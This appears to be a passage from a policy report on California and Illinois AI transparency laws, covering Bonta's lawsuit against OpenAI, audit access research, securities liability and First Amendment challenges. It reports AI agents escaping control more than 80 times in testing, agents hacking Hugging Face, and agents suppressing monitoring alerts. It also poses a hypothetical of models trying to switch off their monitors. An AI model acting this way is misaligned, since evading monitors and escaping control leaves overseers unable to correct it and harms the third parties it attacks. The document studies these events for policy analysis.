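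Anyone can read the framework and form a view on what the promise meant. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether the model had the relevant ability, because that depends on tests that OpenAI chose and interpreted. OpenAI's clarification also appeared in a different document from the promise, so someone who checks only the framework would miss it, much as readers of changelogs miss unannounced framework changes.

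The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no outcome has become public. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard. A similar complaint would be harder to make today because OpenAI designated a separate document as its SB 53 framework in May. A complainant would have to find the promise in that document or persuade the Attorney General that the Preparedness Framework still counts.

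California's first lawsuit over runaway AI agents relies on older law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The Unfair Competition Law covers statements in any channel, so Bonta can use it against OpenAI's public assurances about testing even if the breach never triggered a report under SB 53.

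The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Bonta's investigation has already produced a figure that SB 53 did not. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. This number does not measure confirmed cyberattacks or how serious the cases were, but it is the nearest thing to a count of one developer's incidents. The public learned of it from a lawsuit. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that developers have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some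 cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

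Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told the same program that the case could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A settlement before trial could leave much of that evidence private. Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Such inquiries can take years.

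The lawsuit could make developers less willing to volunteer bad news. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Early in October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta then cited that report against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so saying less would not have been safe either.

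### What legislators and auditors can find out

Legislators know little more than the public about whether developers obey SB 53. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If so, the absence of reports to the Office of Emergency Services could mean either that nothing reportable had happened or that developers were not reporting. Readers face the same problem when a company does not say whether it ran a test.

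SB 53 lets the Office and the Attorney General pass reports to the Legislature, so the gap results partly from how officials apply the law. The Office could say how many reports it has received without revealing anything about their contents. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records about the breach, with little success.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues set California three broad tasks: strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify decisions that will shape how the law works in practice, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

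The later jobs of the report's contributors show how few people have the necessary expertise. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The state needs people who understand frontier models, and it competes for them with the companies it oversees.

Auditors could fill some of the gap, but only if they have enough access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much difference access makes. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's internal activity the auditor had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

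In one task, the auditor received a question and an answer, and had to decide whether the developer had cheated by substituting the model's answer to a different question. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive in this task. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and a larger auditing network mattered more. For detecting lies by language models, a little internal access was crucial, but further access did not always help.

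The cheating test used small models the researchers had built, and the lie test used four openly available language models much weaker than today's best, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier systems. The result on cheating still matters for Illinois, because auditors there will read unredacted documents that would show what the developer reported, but not whether the model gave those answers.

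A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds. Usually no outsider has an independent record of an AI developer's internal test results, so an auditor must rely on the developer's logs or repeat the tests. Goyal and colleagues report that the outside review of OpenAI's breach was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, which three researchers worked on for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact from their report anything that was not already public. A company pays its financial auditor, but it cannot limit the audit to questions it chooses and still receive a clean opinion.

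### When a state report, a prospectus and marketing disagree

Each new required report gives outsiders another statement to compare with what a company tells investors and customers. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that if the statements conflict, a developer may face one claim under the AI law and another under securities or consumer protection law. The three lawyers cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023.

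The main example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company that General Motors owned. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell federal and state regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed. The court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the gaps large enough to support an allegation that the company had known its statements were false.

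The full account of the Cruise accident became public only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit. The full account of an AI incident may not become public in the same way, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. In federal securities cases, investors usually cannot demand a company's documents until a judge has refused to dismiss their claim. They would therefore need to show that the company's public statements contradicted its incident report before they could see the report. State officials already have the report, so they are better placed to notice a contradiction.

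The Cruise ruling also shows how the law treats precise language. Executives had said the cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". The court held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would have understood it to mean only that the car had no safety driver. An industry standard gives "Level 4" a technical definition, so the court could test whether that claim was true.

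Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, therefore advise companies to put every statement about AI through a shared review, use each term in the same sense everywhere and record the facts behind each claim. Companies that do this should contradict themselves less. But they also advise plain, nontechnical wording in public, because courts are less likely to judge it against a definition, and they warn against words such as "all" and "every". Courts often treat a company's general praise of its own safety as puffery, which is not grounds for a lawsuit.

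In a hypothetical case, a developer tells California in a confidential summary that its monitors miss one in five attempts by a model to switch them off. It warns investors that its monitoring "may not be fully effective" and tells customers that it "takes monitoring seriously". The three statements are consistent and a careful lawyer could approve them all, but only the state learns the miss rate.

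Nobody has measured whether the laws make developers vaguer, and the advice of three lawyers does not show what their clients do. But the available examples suggest that they might. Anthropic's prospectus was generally less specific than its Risk Reports, and companies' annual sections on cybersecurity were no more specific when the companies had a history of incidents. Legal review probably makes a developer's statements more consistent partly by removing details from those that carry the most liability. A rule requiring developers to publish particular figures, such as how often monitors fail, would leave less room to remove details.

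### xAI's lawsuit and compelled public statements

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies from censorship and from some laws that force them to speak. xAI has used it to challenge AB 2013, California's law on training data. A ruling for xAI could affect SB 53 and the New York act, because those laws also require developers to publish statements they might not choose to make.

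Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that courts apply to such laws:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
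- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare AI models on the market, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI had also argued that the law would expose trade secrets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that Bernal found this argument too general and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing.

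The legal test a court applies to a required statement depends partly on who receives it. According to PPC Land, Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, not to report to the government. Under a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, a requirement to disclose directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the disclosure counts as commercial speech. That suggests a state can more easily defend a requirement to report confidentially than a requirement to publish.

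Courts can block a reporting law even when the reports go to an agency. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Companies had to give those reports to the Attorney General on request, but did not have to make them public. The judges objected that the law made businesses give opinions about what might harm children.

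The same distinction between fact and opinion decided a climate case on 9 November 2026. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains that the Ninth Circuit, by two votes to one, let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that a second law, requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, is probably unconstitutional because companies would have to make predictive and subjective judgments. Companies had to publish those risk reports on their own websites, as developers must with their safety frameworks.

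A forecast of catastrophic risk from an AI model looks much like a forecast of climate risk. The table applies these rulings to the AI duties. The last column is an inference, since no court appears to have ruled on SB 53.

| Required statement | Recipient | Fact or judgment | Exposure to a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Public | Mostly fact | Moderate; appeal pending |
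| Safety framework | Public | The company's own policy, on topics the state chose | Moderate |
| Catastrophic risk assessment in a transparency report | Public | Mostly judgment | High |
| Internal-use risk summary | Agency | Mostly judgment | Uncertain |
| Critical safety incident report | Agency | Mostly fact | Low |

California can answer that a transparency report comes with a product and helps customers judge it, so it is closer to commercial speech than a climate forecast is. That argument does not cover internal-use summaries, because nobody can buy the models they describe.

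The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's case and cited the court's earlier decisions on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

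Even a narrow win for xAI could change which channel legislators choose. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie public disclosures to products. A cautious legislature might therefore require developers to publish test scores but send risk assessments to an agency. Readers would get figures that are easier to check, but they could lose overall risk ratings unless developers kept publishing them voluntarily. Such ratings let readers see Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk rise during 2026.

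### Four differences from the securities market

Investors trade on what they read, so researchers can measure a disclosure's effect on share prices within minutes. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public exchange, so findings about how prices responded to a filing or a post are of little use there. Findings about what companies chose to publish are more useful. Wang found that companies that lost their private channel under Regulation FD were more likely to go silent when publishing would have helped their competitors. This finding should also apply to AI developers, since they have competitors whether or not they have public shareholders.

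A securities study can average over thousands of companies, so one unusual company hardly affects the result, but the state AI laws cover only a few large developers. Small companies lost analysts on average after Regulation FD, but that average is a poor guide to what any one developer will do. A study of five developers before and after SB 53 also could not easily separate the law's effect from chance. The evidence on enforcement applies better to AI because it concerns the response of many companies to a single event. Companies apparently responded to the Siebel ruling by disclosing more in private, and every large developer will read the first judgment under SB 53.

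**Common standards.** Listed companies report revenue under the same accounting rules, but two AI developers that call a risk "low" may have run different tests and may mean different things by the word. The theory that audited accounts make a manager's forecasts more believable depends on figures outsiders can compare, and AI safety reports contain few. The cybersecurity sections of annual reports are a closer match because they too are mostly prose without standard measures. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that companies wrote those sections much like their peers did, and that investors barely reacted. Safety reports could easily come to resemble one another too. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries, which standardize the format but not the tests.

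An AI developer can harm many people without harming its shareholders much, so any finding that depends on companies disclosing what is material to investors is a poor guide to public safety. This problem affects the mining study least, because the disclosure duty it examined had no materiality threshold and it measured injuries to workers.

The mining result is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. First, the affected mines belonged to companies registered with the SEC, so the result applies more naturally to Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX than to OpenAI. Second, government inspectors had written most of the safety record that the mining companies copied into their filings. AI developers write their own safety reports, and showing those reports to more readers would not make them more accurate.

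### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics argue that requiring companies to publish promises achieves little if nobody checks whether they keep them. Two months after SB 53 became law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

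Events in 2026 largely confirmed this. A watchdog group made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July breach themselves, and reporters linked OpenAI to the hijacked German website. California learned of more than 80 losses of control only after it started asking. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said the law basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. A developer can meet that standard with a weak plan. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which might have caught problems that readers of a published plan cannot see.

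Defenders reply that legislators cannot write good rules for a technology they do not understand. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the xAI appeal, argues that companies should not decide what the public gets to know about their systems.

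Public statements have also helped enforcers. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because OpenAI had published both the promise and its own account of the model's tests. Bonta's claim that OpenAI deceived the public likewise depends on what the company told it. But OpenAI made at least some of the statements in both cases voluntarily, so these cases do not show that SB 53 produced the evidence.

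The critics are right that verification is missing, and the defenders mostly accept that more is needed. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which opposes xAI's lawsuit, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". ARI objected to making SB 53 the national standard. If Congress did that and barred states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place.
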